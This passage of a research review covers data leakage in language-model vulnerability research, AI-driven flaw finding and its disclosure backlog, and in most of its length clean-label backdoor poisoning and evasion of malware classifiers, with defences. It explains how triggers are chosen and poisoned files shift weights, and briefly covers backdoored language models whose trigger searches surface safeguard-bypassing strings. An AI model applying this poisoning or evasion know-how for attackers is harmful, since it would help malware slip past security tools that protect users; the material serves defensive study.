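Leakage is hard to rule out with language models because the public text and code they train on may include the test data. Evertz and colleagues checked 72 language-model papers for nine pitfalls. Papers on repairing vulnerabilities had the most, with an average of 27.8% of the pitfalls fully present, followed by papers on detecting vulnerabilities, with 23.7%. The average was 15.3% in papers on fuzzing, which means feeding a program many odd inputs until it crashes.

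Evertz and colleagues measured the effect of leakage by training a small code model, CodeT5+, separately on Devign, DiverseVul and PrimeVul, then repeating the training with part of the test set mixed in. Adding 20% of the test examples raised the F1 score by 0.08 to 0.11, and the score kept rising almost linearly as they added more. This is a severe form of leakage because the model trained on both the test functions and their labels. A commercial model that had only seen the same code online might gain less.

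The researchers also looked for signs of real leakage in seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3. They gave each model the first half of each of 100 commit messages and 100 functions from PrimeVul to complete. No model reproduced any of them, even when a 75% overlap in wording counted as a match. This is reassuring, but a model can probably benefit from code it has seen without being able to reproduce it, and all seven models are now old.

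Many code models read only the first 512 tokens of a function. In their third experiment, Evertz and colleagues counted the tokens in every function labelled vulnerable in the three datasets and reported that 49.3% exceeded this limit. However, the counts they list give 50.5% overall, ranging from 41.7% in Devign to 64.9% in PrimeVul. About 29% exceeded 1,024 tokens. In one known flaw from 2014, the faulty line comes after the 512th token, so a model with this limit would have to call the function vulnerable based on code that contains no mistake. Of the 15 papers on vulnerability detection in the review, eight used at least one model with a limit of 512 tokens or less.

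### Agents that can run the code

By late 2026, the most capable systems for finding vulnerabilities are instead language-model agents, which are models that use tools over many steps. An agent can open other files to see how callers use a function, build the program, write an input that should trigger the suspected flaw, and run the program on it. If the program then writes outside its memory, the flaw is real regardless of how any dataset labels the code. Developers can run the same input again after the repair to check that the flaw is gone.

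Running code in this way removes much of the dependence on labels. A crash proves that a bug exists, but not that an attacker could reach it in normal use. Some flaws, such as a missing permission check, cause no crash, so somebody has to decide what the program should have done. A failed attempt proves little, because the agent may have chosen the wrong input. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, therefore counts both crashes and unproven hypotheses as "candidates" in its own search for flaws (*About this dashboard*, 2026).

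Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found under 20% of the vulnerabilities in CyberGym, an academic benchmark, at the beginning of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. It would therefore be a mistake to judge current agents by older classifiers' low scores on PrimeVul. Those scores are evidence about the models tested and the task they were given. In 2024, GPT-4 had to judge one function at a time, with no access to the rest of the program and no way to test its answer.

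### More findings than repairs

Finding flaws is now faster than dealing with them. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its strongest models so that they can look for flaws in important software. Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself and reports flaws to their maintainers, the people who look after the code, many of them volunteers. By 2 November its models had produced 37,966 candidates. A public ledger lists 7,349 of them, and Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, breaks these down using a count by the security company VulnCheck:

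| Status in the ledger | Findings |
|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |

(The article describes the 4,866 as almost 13% of the 5,276 findings that are neither duplicates nor withdrawn. They are 92% of those, and about 13% of all 37,966 candidates.)

The figure of 217 probably undercounts the repairs. Anthropic (2026) lists 629 patched flaws on its dashboard, out of 5,087 reported to 680 projects by the same date. According to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article on a German technology site, the figures differ because the 629 include every flaw for which the maintainers have published a fix, whether or not they answered the report. Neither number includes flaws that companies such as Microsoft or Cisco found in their own products and fixed quietly.

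Even on the higher count, the backlog is growing. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quotes figures showing that 97 of 1,596 reported flaws had a patch on 22 May. The patched share has since doubled, from 6% to 12%, while the number of reported flaws without a known patch has tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Many of the reports are recent, so some repairs may need more time. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is harsher, noting that the ledger gained 4,613 findings but only 15 fixes between 8 September and 2 November. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and because Anthropic updates the ledger in occasional batches, two months of it is a weak basis for a trend.

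The first delay is human review, which happens before maintainers are notified. In October Anthropic had more than 29,000 candidate findings, and people had reviewed about 6,000. Reviewers judged 94.2% of the findings they checked to be real, but KIberblick notes that this rate covers only 6,376 findings, about 17% of the total, and counts duplicates and flaws that maintainers decline to fix as valid. Because Anthropic prioritizes the most serious findings, the reviewed ones may not be typical of the rest.

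Projects that do not want to wait can sign up for Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* and receive unreviewed reports, which their maintainers then have to check. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had assessed 25 of 34 published reports by early November. Nineteen were not vulnerabilities, and the other six (24%) were of low severity. Curl is one heavily examined project and cannot represent all open-source software, but 24% is far below 94.2%. Part of the gap may come from differences in what each side counts as a vulnerability.

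Claude's severity ratings also differ from those of maintainers, which makes it harder to decide what to fix first. In an analysis that KIberblick cites, Claude rated 91.5% of findings as critical or high, while maintainers gave 51.3% those ratings. By November, VulnCheck had traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic and knew of only two that had been exploited.

KIberblick runs a much smaller search and reports that maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it sent to 15 projects. It checks each finding and attaches evidence that the maintainer can reproduce. The company is describing its own service, but this practice plausibly explains the fix rate, because a maintainer who can quickly trigger a flaw does not have to spend hours deciding whether it exists.

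Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced on 16 November that maintainers would have less time to fix flaws before Anthropic publishes them. Starting with reports made in January 2027, the period will fall from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. Anthropic's reason is that different models increasingly find the same flaws, so flaws that used to stay secret for months may no longer do so. The shorter deadlines do not apply to findings that no person has reviewed, and Anthropic will negotiate longer ones for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure. It also promises to supply a patch or workaround where it can, though maintainers will still have to check that the patch breaks nothing else.

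## Poisoned samples in the threat feeds that train malware classifiers

Antivirus companies need harmless files as much as malicious ones to train malware detectors. A detector trained without examples of in-house accounting software, or of programs built with an uncommon compiler, may flag them as malware. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) puts the number of labelled files needed at tens to hundreds of millions. Companies therefore often rely on threat feeds such as VirusTotal, which also supply the antivirus verdicts used as labels. Anyone, including malware writers, can submit files to these feeds.

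An attacker who submits files to a threat feed doesn't choose their labels. Label spoofing tricks the engines into flagging harmless apps. A clean-label backdoor works with correct labels. The attacker submits harmless files that all contain the same trigger, here a combination of feature values. The engines correctly label the files benign, and an analyst who took one apart would find nothing malicious in it. A model trained on these files may learn to treat the trigger as a sign of harmlessness, and the attacker then adds the trigger to malware.

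### How harmless files shift a weight

An invented classifier shows the mechanism. It gives each feature a weight, adds up the weights of the features that a file has, and calls the file malicious if the total is above zero. The weights come from the training data:

weight = ln(share of malicious files with the feature / share of benign files with the feature)

The training set contains 100,000 malicious and 100,000 benign files. An odd version number occurs in 20 files of each kind, so its weight is ln(1) = 0. An attacker now submits 1,000 harmless programs with that version number. The feature then occurs in 1,020 of 101,000 benign files (1.01%) but still in only 0.02% of the malicious ones, and its weight falls to ln(0.02/1.01), or about −3.9. The classifier used to catch malware with this version number if its other features added up to 3.0, but the total is now −0.9 and the classifier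 lets it through.

The poisoned files make up 0.5% of the training set and otherwise barely change the classifier. Only 0.02% of ordinary malware has the unusual version number, so a test on ordinary malware would show almost no loss of recall.

If the feature were common, appearing in 10% of the files in each class, the same 1,000 programs would move its weight only to −0.09. Rare values give the attacker more influence, but they also make the poisoned files look unlike other benign files, and the defender can search for that difference.

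### Using explanations to choose a trigger

A commercial classifier may combine hundreds of decision trees, so it has no simple weights like these to read. Severi and colleagues instead used SHAP, an explanation method that divides the model's score for a file into a contribution from each feature, positive if the feature pushed the score towards "malicious" and negative if towards "benign". Adding up the contributions over many files shows which features the model relies on and which values it has little evidence about. The attacker doesn't need the company's own model for this, because a stand-in trained on similar data also works.

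They built two kinds of trigger. One sets influential features to values that are rare or give the model little information, as in the invented example. The other, stealthier kind copies a combination of values that already occurs in real harmless files.

The main experiments used EMBER, a public dataset with 600,000 labelled Windows programs for training, each described by 2,351 features. The other experiments used 10,000 PDF files from the Contagio collection and about 129,000 Android apps from DREBIN. The last column of the table counts only malware that the model detected before the attack.

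| Files and model | Features in the trigger | Poisoned share of training set | Triggered malware still detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows, boosted trees (LightGBM) | 8, chosen freely | 1% | under 3% |
| Windows, neural network | 32, chosen freely | 1% | 5% |
| Windows, boosted trees | 17 that an attacker can really change | 1% | 56–59% |
| PDF, random forest | 30, changeable | 1.5% | 21% |
| Android, linear model | 30, changeable | 2% | 43% |

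The first two rows overstate the danger. Most EMBER features are scrambled summaries of a file's contents, which an attacker cannot set to a chosen value. Severi and colleagues could change only 17 features independently in arbitrary programs. They tested their editing tool with two triggers, each on 100 harmless and 100 malicious programs. All the harmless programs that accepted the trigger kept their benign label, but only 61% to 66% of the malicious ones still did their damage. A malware author who can test and rebuild the program would presumably do better.

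Weaker attackers had less success. When the attacker was limited to a stand-in model and the 17 changeable features, the classifier still detected 55% to 57% of triggered malware. When the attacker also had only a fifth of the training data and used the stealthier trigger, detection fell by about 11 percentage points at 1% poisoning and 40 at 4%. All these attackers knew which features the model used, information a company might keep secret.

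### Protecting one family or one file

Most criminals need a backdoor only for their own malware, since they gain nothing by protecting their competitors. In *Jigsaw Puzzle*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022) designed a trigger that works only in combination with traits shared by the attacker's own malware family. To find it, they alternated between adjusting the trigger and retraining a local copy of the classifier. They rewarded triggers that hid the chosen family and penalised those that hid other malware.

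Yang and colleagues tested the attack on 149,534 Android apps from 2015 and 2016, and poisoned 0.1% of the training set, or about 100 harmless apps. Across ten families, the trigger hid 74% to 98% of the attacker's malware. It also hid 9% to 66% of other malware that carried it, so the selectivity was sometimes poor, mostly for families that closely resemble other malware. The F1 score on ordinary apps stayed between 0.923 and 0.928, compared with 0.926 for a model trained on clean data. When they limited the trigger to features they could add by transplanting code from harmless apps, and counted the side effects of that code, the attack still hid 79% to 93% of the malware in the three families they tried.

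Jigsaw Puzzle's narrower backdoor is harder to detect. MNTD, a method for inspecting finished models, trains thousands of small models, half of them with random backdoors, then trains another model to tell the two halves apart. Its detection score (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing) was 0.919 against the stealthier attack by Severi and colleagues, but between 0.52 and 0.55 against Jigsaw Puzzle. The first test used Windows files and a 4% poisoning rate, while the second used Android files. But MNTD scored 0.960 against an ordinary backdoor in the same Android data, so the change of platform doesn't explain the drop by itself.

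Shapira, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Being Single Has Benefits. Instance Poisoning to Deceive Malware Classifiers*, narrowed the target further, to a single malicious file. Their trigger is three extra sections in a Windows program, which do not affect how it runs. They poisoned the harmless files most similar to the target and repeated the experiment for 23,400 targets in EMBER. To reduce detection of the target to zero, they had to poison an average of 7.5% of the training data for a neural network and 8.7% for boosted trees. Overall accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

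In EMBER, 8.7% is about 52,000 files. Shapira and colleagues estimate that an attacker targeting a real company would need "a few million", which would be 7.5% of a training set of some 40 million. They suggest submitting the files through a large botnet, or hiding the trigger in a contribution to a popular code library so that innocent developers spread it in their own products, but they tested neither method. With the second, the attacker would also lose the ability to choose files carefully, which made the attack much more efficient.

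A smaller target doesn't by itself reduce the share of training data an attacker must poison. Jigsaw Puzzle needed about a hundredth of the share that instance poisoning did, probably because Yang and colleagues fitted the trigger to the malware it had to hide, while Shapira and colleagues used the same simple trigger for everything.

### Altered malware labelled as benign

In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026), Košťál and Jureček tested what happens when the labels are also wrong. They ran five programs that automatically alter Windows malware to evade a classifier, and published the best altered version of each file. One set has 44,347 files labelled by malware family, and the other has 33,596 labelled by type, such as spyware. After alteration, EMBER's 2018 classifier missed 98.35% of the files it had previously detected in the first set and 92.20% in the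 second. That classifier is easy to evade, since it had detected only 42% of the first set's originals. Košťál and Jureček acknowledge that many of the files evade only weaker classifiers.

They then trained new classifiers on data that included some of the altered files. On the family set, a classifier trained without altered files missed 26.1% of the altered malware. A classifier trained on data in which 0.5% of the files were altered and labelled as benign missed 92.8%. Both classifiers had an F1 score of 0.996 on ordinary files, so the usual tests would not have revealed the damage.

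This attack assumes more power than a clean-label one, because the poisoned files are malware and the attacker has to get every one of them mislabeled. Košťál and Jureček imagine a company that takes its labels from another classifier, and the 92.8% applies if that classifier is fooled every time. A pool of antivirus engines would be harder to fool than a single product. In an earlier test they cite, an average of about 35 VirusTotal engines still flagged the altered malware, down from 47, so the files would have counted as malicious at any of the usual thresholds.

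The attack can also backfire. When at most a tenth of the added files were mislabeled, the new classifiers generally caught altered malware better than the original classifier did. On the family set, they did worse than the original once the mislabeled share reached a fifth.

The family set is not very varied, which probably exaggerates the effect of poisoning. A classifier trained on the family set's original files found only 27.5% of the malware in the type set. On the type set, the unpoisoned classifier already missed 72.9% of altered malware, so poisoning could add fewer misses.

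### Searching the training data for poison

Outlier removal discards files that look unusual. Severi and colleagues tried Isolation Forest, which repeatedly splits the data at random and flags the files isolated after the fewest splits. It found all 6,000 poisoned files with rare or uninformative trigger values, and detection of malware carrying the trigger recovered to 99%. It also discarded between 11,000 and 15,000 of the 300,000 genuine benign files. The method worked only after they reduced the data to the 32 most important features; with all the features, it found about 1% of the poisoned files.

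Isolation Forest found at most 204 of the 6,000 files when the stealthier trigger was used. That seemed tolerable at the time because the trigger was weak, leaving about 83% of the malware detected even without a defence. *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues, 2026) shows that attackers can avoid most of this loss of effectiveness by poisoning harmless files that resemble malware. The table gives the paper's results for boosted trees at 1% poisoning, on the 2018 and 2024 versions of EMBER. "Success" is the share of detected malware that the trigger hides if nobody cleans the data, and "found" is the share of poisoned files that Isolation Forest removes.

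| Trigger values | Success, 2018 | Found, 2018 | Success, 2024 | Found, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare values | 97.9% | 100% | 99.1% | 100% |
| High but not extreme values | 93.7% | 6.3% | 92.7% | 29.1% |
| Values that occur together in harmless files | 86.9% | 0.0% | 72.3% | 2.6% |

The last row shows the stealthier trigger from 2020. It succeeded 47% of the time on the 2018 data and 7% on the 2024 data with randomly chosen files, so most of the difference came from the choice of files. Utomo and colleagues changed lists of features rather than working programs, so their results don't show how many real files could carry such triggers. Still, a company that relies on outlier removal should assume it catches only careless attackers.

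Clustering is based on the opposite assumption, that poisoned files resemble one another because they share a trigger. A simple version tested in 2020 removed 3,825 of the 6,000 poisoned files, but it also removed 102,251 benign files, a third of the benign data. Detection of triggered malware rose only from 59% to 74%.

A later method works better and does not need any files known to be clean. Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments*, describe it roughly as follows:

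1. Keep only the most important features (16 for EMBER) and cluster the files labelled benign.
2. Assume that the largest cluster is clean, and train a model on it together with all the malware.
3. Add the clusters that the model classifies best, retrain, and repeat until 80% of the clusters are in.
4. Discard the rest and train the final model.

Poisoned clusters should come last, because they are hard for a model that has not learned the trigger to classify. The method cut the attack's success rate from 34% to 7% when 1% of the data was poisoned, and from 99% to 6% when 4% was poisoned. With 2% poisoned, the attack still succeeded 21% of the time, but a refined way of choosing which clusters to discard reduced that to 6%. The refined version also kept the stealthier trigger's success rate below 2%.

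This defence causes more false alarms because the clusters it discards include unusual but genuine software. The final model flagged about 2.05% of benign files, compared with 1.65% for a variant that kept the suspicious files but overwrote their most important features. However, that variant failed as a defence. Against the stealthier trigger at 1% poisoning, the attack succeeded 36% of the time with the variant and 9% of the time with no defence.

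Clustering fails if the poisoned files do not gather in small clusters of their own. Severi and colleagues point out that an attacker could scatter the files by mixing important and unimportant features in the trigger, though this would make the attack somewhat less successful. The balance of the data may also matter. EMBER has equal numbers of malicious and benign files, but *RPP* (2026), a paper on certified detection of poisoned samples, reports that backdoors are easier to plant in imbalanced datasets and that existing defences work less well there.

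### Trusted data

Testing a new model on files known to be clean doesn't reveal a backdoor. A more specific check by Shapira and colleagues retests 20 stored samples of every malware family after each retraining. It caught about 99% of attacks that had made a whole family harder to detect. It could not usefully detect instance poisoning, because a setting sensitive enough to catch 73% of the attacks also raised an alarm in 70% of harmless cases. It would probably miss Jigsaw Puzzle as well, since the protected family remains detectable until the attacker adds the trigger.

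Clean files are more useful for repairing a model. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *PBP*, identify the neurons that behave abnormally in a poisoned network and retrain it to weaken their influence. With clean data equal to 1% of the training set, they reduced attack success from 100% to almost zero, and the method also worked against Jigsaw Puzzle. When Severi and colleagues tried an older repair method on a botnet detector in 2024, 1% clean data did not stop the attack, 5% cut its success from about 65% to 30%, and even 10% did not eliminate it.

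Both methods apply to neural networks, while many malware classifiers use decision trees. Both also depend on the supposedly clean files being clean. For EMBER, 1% is 6,000 files, which would take one analyst 75 working days to check at the 2016 estimate of 80 a day. Newer research often makes the same assumption. *SCR* (2026), a method for finding poisoned images, for example, requires a small set of trusted, correctly labeled examples.

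### Records, limits and rollback

None of these studies tests the administrative defences, but the attacks suggest where those defences would fail. A provenance record stores who submitted each file, when and by what route, so a company that finds one poisoned file can remove everything else from the same source. The record helps much less if the attacker submits through thousands of infected computers, and it implicates innocent developers if they have spread the trigger through a shared library.

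Limiting the number of training files accepted from each source works best against attacks that need many files. With a limit of ten files per account, instance poisoning with three million files would take 300,000 accounts, while the Jigsaw Puzzle experiment would have taken about ten accounts. A larger training set would raise the number for Jigsaw Puzzle, but a limit strict enough to stop a patient attacker would also exclude legitimate companies that submit a lot of software.

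Rollback means returning to a model from before the poisoning. To do this, the company has to know when the poisoning began and still have a model and dataset from before then. Because a backdoor causes no visible errors until someone uses it, the poisoned files may have been in the training data for years. The older model will also miss more of the newer malware, so rollback is a stopgap while the company cleans its data and retrains.

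### Language models and deployed products

A company that fine-tunes a language model to detect malware faces a similar risk if outsiders supply the examples. The closest research concerns other uses of language models. *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025) examines an attacker who controls only the fine-tuning data and wants the model to produce a harmful text in response to a trigger. *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025) deals with text classifiers that an attacker has trained on altered labels and published for others to use.

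Anyone who downloads a model usually cannot inspect its training data. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for finding backdoor triggers in that situation, reports that testing a list of candidate strings and ranking them by effect recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor works well. Three automatic search methods never found the trigger and instead produced strings that bypass the model's safeguards in general. A malware trigger may be harder to list in advance, because it can be a combination of ordinary properties rather than a particular string. None of these three studies tests a model fine-tuned for security detection.

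None of the studies of malware classifiers report a confirmed backdoor in a deployed security product. The VirusTotal incident of 2020 involved suspicious uploads but no known trigger. The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that none exists, because a backdoored product would pass its maker's ordinary tests. An investigator who found malware the product had missed would also have to show that poisoned training files were the reason.

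## Malware altered to pass Windows and Android detectors

An attacker who cannot reach a detector's training data can still alter the malware until the detector no longer flags it. Researchers often study this evasion by changing a list of features and checking whether the model's output changes. A criminal has a harder task because the altered file must still run and steal passwords or encrypt the disk.

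A hypothetical Android detector adds up feature weights and flags any app with a total above zero. A malicious app scores 1.2, including 1.5 for the permission to send text messages. Removing the permission would lower the score to −0.3, but the app needs it to make money by sending premium-rate texts. The attacker could instead add a harmless settings screen with a weight of −1.6, but the screen needs its own function calls and images. If their weights add up to 0.6, the app scores 0.2 and the detector still flags it.

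### The attack stated formally

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, gave the standard statement of the problem. In slightly simplified notation, x is the original program, φ(x) its features and f the detector. The attacker looks for an allowed transformation T, usually a series of small changes, such that

f(φ(T(x))) = benign

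The altered program's features are φ(x) + δ + η, where δ is the change the attacker wanted and η represents the "side-effect features" that come with it, like the function calls and images in the example. The attacker usually can't calculate η in advance because it depends on the program receiving the new code.

The paper proves that a working attack on the program can exist only if an attack on the feature list exists within the same limits. The reverse holds if the attacker can produce every permitted feature change exactly, which is roughly true for image pixels but seldom for software. A successful attack on a feature list therefore shows only that a working attack on the program may exist.

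Pierazzi and colleagues require four things of a realistic attack:

- Available transformations: the attacker must be able to make the changes automatically. Adding code is usually safe, while removing it may break the malware.
- Preserved behaviour: the program must still do its job. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so researchers run tests or allow only changes that cannot affect behaviour.
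- Plausibility: the result must look like an ordinary program to someone who inspects it.
- Resistance to preprocessing: the changes must survive any clean-up before the model sees the file, such as the removal of unused permissions or code that never runs.

(Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues (2025), in the paper's extended version, list "absent artifacts" in place of the fourth.)

The researchers' own attack transplanted code from harmless Android apps into malicious ones. The added code was set to run only under conditions that are never met, which is hard to detect with static analysis, the examination of a program without running it. The attacker knew everything about the target detectors, DREBIN and Sec-SVM. Sec-SVM is a version of DREBIN that spreads its weights over more features, so an attacker has to change more of them. Every altered app that the researchers' software managed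 to build evaded both detectors, and building one took minutes on average. This 100% success rate excludes apps on which the software crashed, and the researchers tested whether the altered apps worked only by installing and starting them.

Even without an attack, Sec-SVM detected only 4,108 of the 5,952 malicious test apps (69%), compared with 5,330 (90%) for DREBIN.

### Windows attacks and the Cylance bypass

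A Windows program can carry extra bytes at its end, extra sections, or filler in unused gaps and still run as before. MalGAN, an early system from 2017, trained one neural network to add features that would fool another. Dautartas, Kurasova and colleagues point out in *Learning to Look Benign* (2026) that MalGAN worked on feature lists, with no demonstration of matching changes to real files. Later attacks did change files. In 2018, researchers appended bytes computed to fool MalConv, a neural network that reads raw bytes, and Gym-Malware learned by trial and error which changes to a file would help it evade detection. GAMMA (2021) inserts content from harmless programs while keeping the additions small.

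Cylance's commercial antivirus program, which relied heavily on machine learning, failed in a similar way in 2019. Researchers at the security company Skylight Cyber studied the copy installed on their own computer and found that it rated files as safer if they resembled a certain video game. When they appended strings from the game to known malware, without changing the malicious code, the program passed most of the samples they tried. *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues, 2026) cites the public notice about this flaw as evidence that partial knowledge of a commercial system can be enough to evade it.

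Adding content to malware can still fool newer models. Every Windows program contains a list of the system functions it imports, and Dautartas and colleagues added entries typical of a chosen kind of harmless software, such as office tools. Twenty extra imports cut their detector's recall from 87.5% to 30%, and 99% of the malware that got through was classified as the intended kind of software. They also altered real files and submitted them to VirusTotal, where the number of engines flagging a file fell by 54.5% on average. The detector was trained on only 3,799 programs, so the drop in recall may not apply to one trained on millions. The VirusTotal result is stronger evidence, although nearly half of the detections remained on average, so using the altered files would still be risky for an attacker.

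### An attacker who sees only verdicts

Many published attacks guide their search with the detector's score, which rises or falls a little with each change. But a deployed product may reveal only "malicious" or "benign". *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack designed for this situation.

The attacker first builds a stand-in detector from separate data, then trains a program against it by reinforcement learning, in which the program tries actions and receives rewards or penalties. At each step, the program either adds a piece of code from a harmless app to the malware or submits the malware for a verdict. Evasion earns a large reward, while each addition and each failed submission brings a small penalty. The program learns a general strategy for what to add and when to submit, which the attacker can then use on new malware and other detectors.

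McFadden and colleagues combined seven Android detectors, three feature sets and two training periods in 42 ways. They used each combination as both stand-in and target, which gave 1,764 (42 × 42) pairings. In every attack, the attacker drew on the same stock of code, saw only the target's verdicts and could submit each malicious app up to 20 times. In the "matched" pairings, the stand-in and the target differed only in their training data.

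| Attack | Success, matched | Queries per app, matched | Success, all pairings | Queries per app, all pairings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 96.6% | 3.6 | 78.8% | 7.4 |
| APG (Pierazzi and colleagues' method) | 77.7% | 6.5 | 65.2% | 9.3 |
| AdvDroidZero | 61.5% | 10.6 | 61.5% | 10.6 |
| EvadeDroid | 69.7% | 9.9 | 56.6% | 11.7 |
| Random choices | 62.6% | 10.0 | 59.4% | 10.4 |

The last row is the most worrying for defenders because an attacker who added code at random and submitted at random moments still succeeded 59.4% of the time. Most of the danger therefore comes from having suitable code to add. Learning the strategy raised success by another 19 percentage points and took three fewer queries per app. The comparison also somewhat disadvantages AdvDroidZero and EvadeDroid, which normally use the target's scores but here had only the stand-in's.

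REPLICANT's success rate fell to 73.0% when the stand-in differed from the target in design, features and training period all at once. Reacting to the target's verdicts greatly improved success. When McFadden and colleagues altered malware until it passed the stand-in and then submitted it to the target without further changes, only 43.3% got through.

The researchers calculated each addition's effect on the features from records and did not rebuild the apps, so these rates don't account for failed transplants or unexpected side effects and are not forecasts for real products. The results also depend on the labels. With a VirusTotal threshold of 4 instead of 2, REPLICANT's success rose from 78.8% to 94.1%, partly because cleaner labels gave the attacker a better substitute model.

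### Adversarial training

The most common defence is to attack one's own detector, add the successful samples to the training data with the label "malicious", and retrain. In theory this solves two nested problems:

minimise over θ: the average over training examples (x, y) of [ maximum over allowed T of L(f_θ(φ(T(x))), y) ]

Here θ is the model's adjustable settings, y is the correct label, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The inner problem finds the most damaging change to each malicious file, and the outer problem finds the settings that do best against those changes. Changing the settings also changes which attack is worst, so after a single round of retraining the attacker may just exploit a different weakness.

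Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models*, compared one round of attack and retraining with several. They trained a random forest on EMBER's features for each of three Windows malware families and attacked it with MAB-Malware, a tool that learns which file changes evade detection. In the multi-round version, they attacked each new model, added the altered files to those from all earlier rounds, and retrained until the attack found almost nothing new, which took three to five rounds.

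| Family | Evasion, no defence | Evasion, one round | Evasion, repeated rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mokes | 95.8% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Strab | 77.4% | 45.3% | 1.9% |
| DCRat | 96.0% | 90.0% | 0% |

For DCRat, one round barely helped. The attack produced 155 new evasive files in each of the first three rounds and then stopped working. Accuracy on unaltered files did not fall, and for Strab it rose from 90% to 98%.

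Each experiment used only 250 malicious and 250 benign files, and the reported percentages suggest that about 50 of the malicious files were used for testing. Even if none of 50 files evades a detector, the true evasion rate could be as high as about 6%. The paper also reports that the average number of queries needed to evade the Strab detector rose from 31 to 3,118, but an evasion rate of 1.9% corresponds to a single file, so the second figure is probably the number of queries for one success. Precision was 98% to 100% after repeated training, but there were too few benign files to distinguish a false-positive rate of 0.01% from one of 2%, and a 2% rate would be ruinous in practice.

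Jurečková and colleagues ran the test attack afresh against the final model, so it did adapt, but they used the same tool that had produced the training examples. McFadden and colleagues ran a more revealing test, using a different attack. They hardened seven detectors for 15 rounds, once with a version of REPLICANT that has access to the detector's scores and once with APG, and then attacked the hardened detectors with both.

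| Hardened with | Evasion by REPLICANT | Evasion by APG | F1 score in the first month |
|---|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 9.9% | 16.3% | 74.8% |
| APG | 62.4% | 35.6% | 77.3% |

Training against REPLICANT protects detectors better than training against APG, probably because REPLICANT tries many different ways to evade detection while it learns, whereas APG always picks the addition that lowers the detector's score most. In the first month, detectors hardened with REPLICANT had an F1 score 5.6 points lower than the unhardened ones, which scored 80.4%. Over three years without updates, the hardened detectors did slightly better on ordinary apps than the unhardened ones (29.5% against 26.7%), but both scores are too low to be usable. A company can't tell from F1 alone how many extra false alarms to expect.

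The protection also depends heavily on what code the attacker can add. In another experiment, McFadden and colleagues hardened the detectors using only half the stock of code. An attacker limited to the same half succeeded 8.7% of the time, compared with 91.3% for one with the full stock. Defenders can enlarge the stock or draw on published collections of altered malware, such as Košťál and Jureček's, but criminals can take code from any new harmless app.

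Hardened detectors also lose their resistance to evasion during ordinary updates. When the team retrained them on 400 newly labelled apps a month, the evasion rate rose from 0.1% to 19.4%. Including new attack samples in each update kept the rate at 0.6% and barely lowered the F1 score, which was 49.0% compared with 49.8% for ordinary updates alone. But the attacker kept using a strategy learned at the start, so 0.6% is a best case.

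### Monotone detectors

The attacks that add code all exploit one property of ordinary detectors, which is that signs of harmlessness can cancel signs of malice. A monotone detector rules this out, because raising a feature's value never lowers its score. Write s for the score and t for the alert threshold, and suppose that the attacker's changes can raise features but never lower them, so φ(T(x)) ≥ φ(x) for every feature. For any file the detector already flags,

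s(φ(T(x))) ≥ s(φ(x)) ≥ t

The altered file is flagged too, however much the attacker adds and however well they know the model.

*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) shows that a monotone score is not enough to protect a detector if attackers can reduce its features. EMBER's features include the share of each character in a program's readable text. Adding text made of other characters lowers that share, which can lower the score. The researchers therefore chose 40 features that are hard to reduce without the malware's source code, such as the number of imported functions. They ran eight attacks, with a limit of 60 seconds each, on 200 malicious Windows files that the detector had caught.

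| Detector | Features | Area under the ROC curve | Malware that no attack got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | EMBER | 96.2% | 81.0% |
| Monotone boosted trees | EMBER | 92.7% | 73.5% |
| Random forest | The 40 chosen features | 94.6% | 98.5% |
| Monotone boosted trees | The 40 chosen features | 76.2% | 100% |
| Random forest | EMBER features that sample attacks never lowered | 95.2% | 100% |

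On EMBER, the monotone model was easier to evade than the ordinary one. With the 40 features, it resisted every attack but was poor at detecting malware. The ordinary random forest on the same features seems a much better compromise, as Gimenez and colleagues also say. However, no proof guarantees its 98.5% or the 100% in the last row. The attacks were off-the-shelf and ran for only a minute, so someone who studied the random forest for a week might evade it more often.

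The paper also proves the converse, that any detector that resists a given set of changes can be rewritten as a monotone detector on suitably reworked features. So in principle the loss of accuracy comes from the choice of features. For example, if attackers can swap one system function for an equivalent one, the count of the first falls and the count of the second rises, but the sum stays the same and is safe to use. ERDALT, the system that Gimenez and colleagues built on this idea, learns such combinations from examples of attacks. It resisted the attacks on 96.0% of files and had an area under the curve of 93.0%. Adversarial training gave about the same resistance (roughly 95%) and a higher area under the curve, 97.6% with a random forest. ERDALT's guarantee covers only the kinds of change in its examples.

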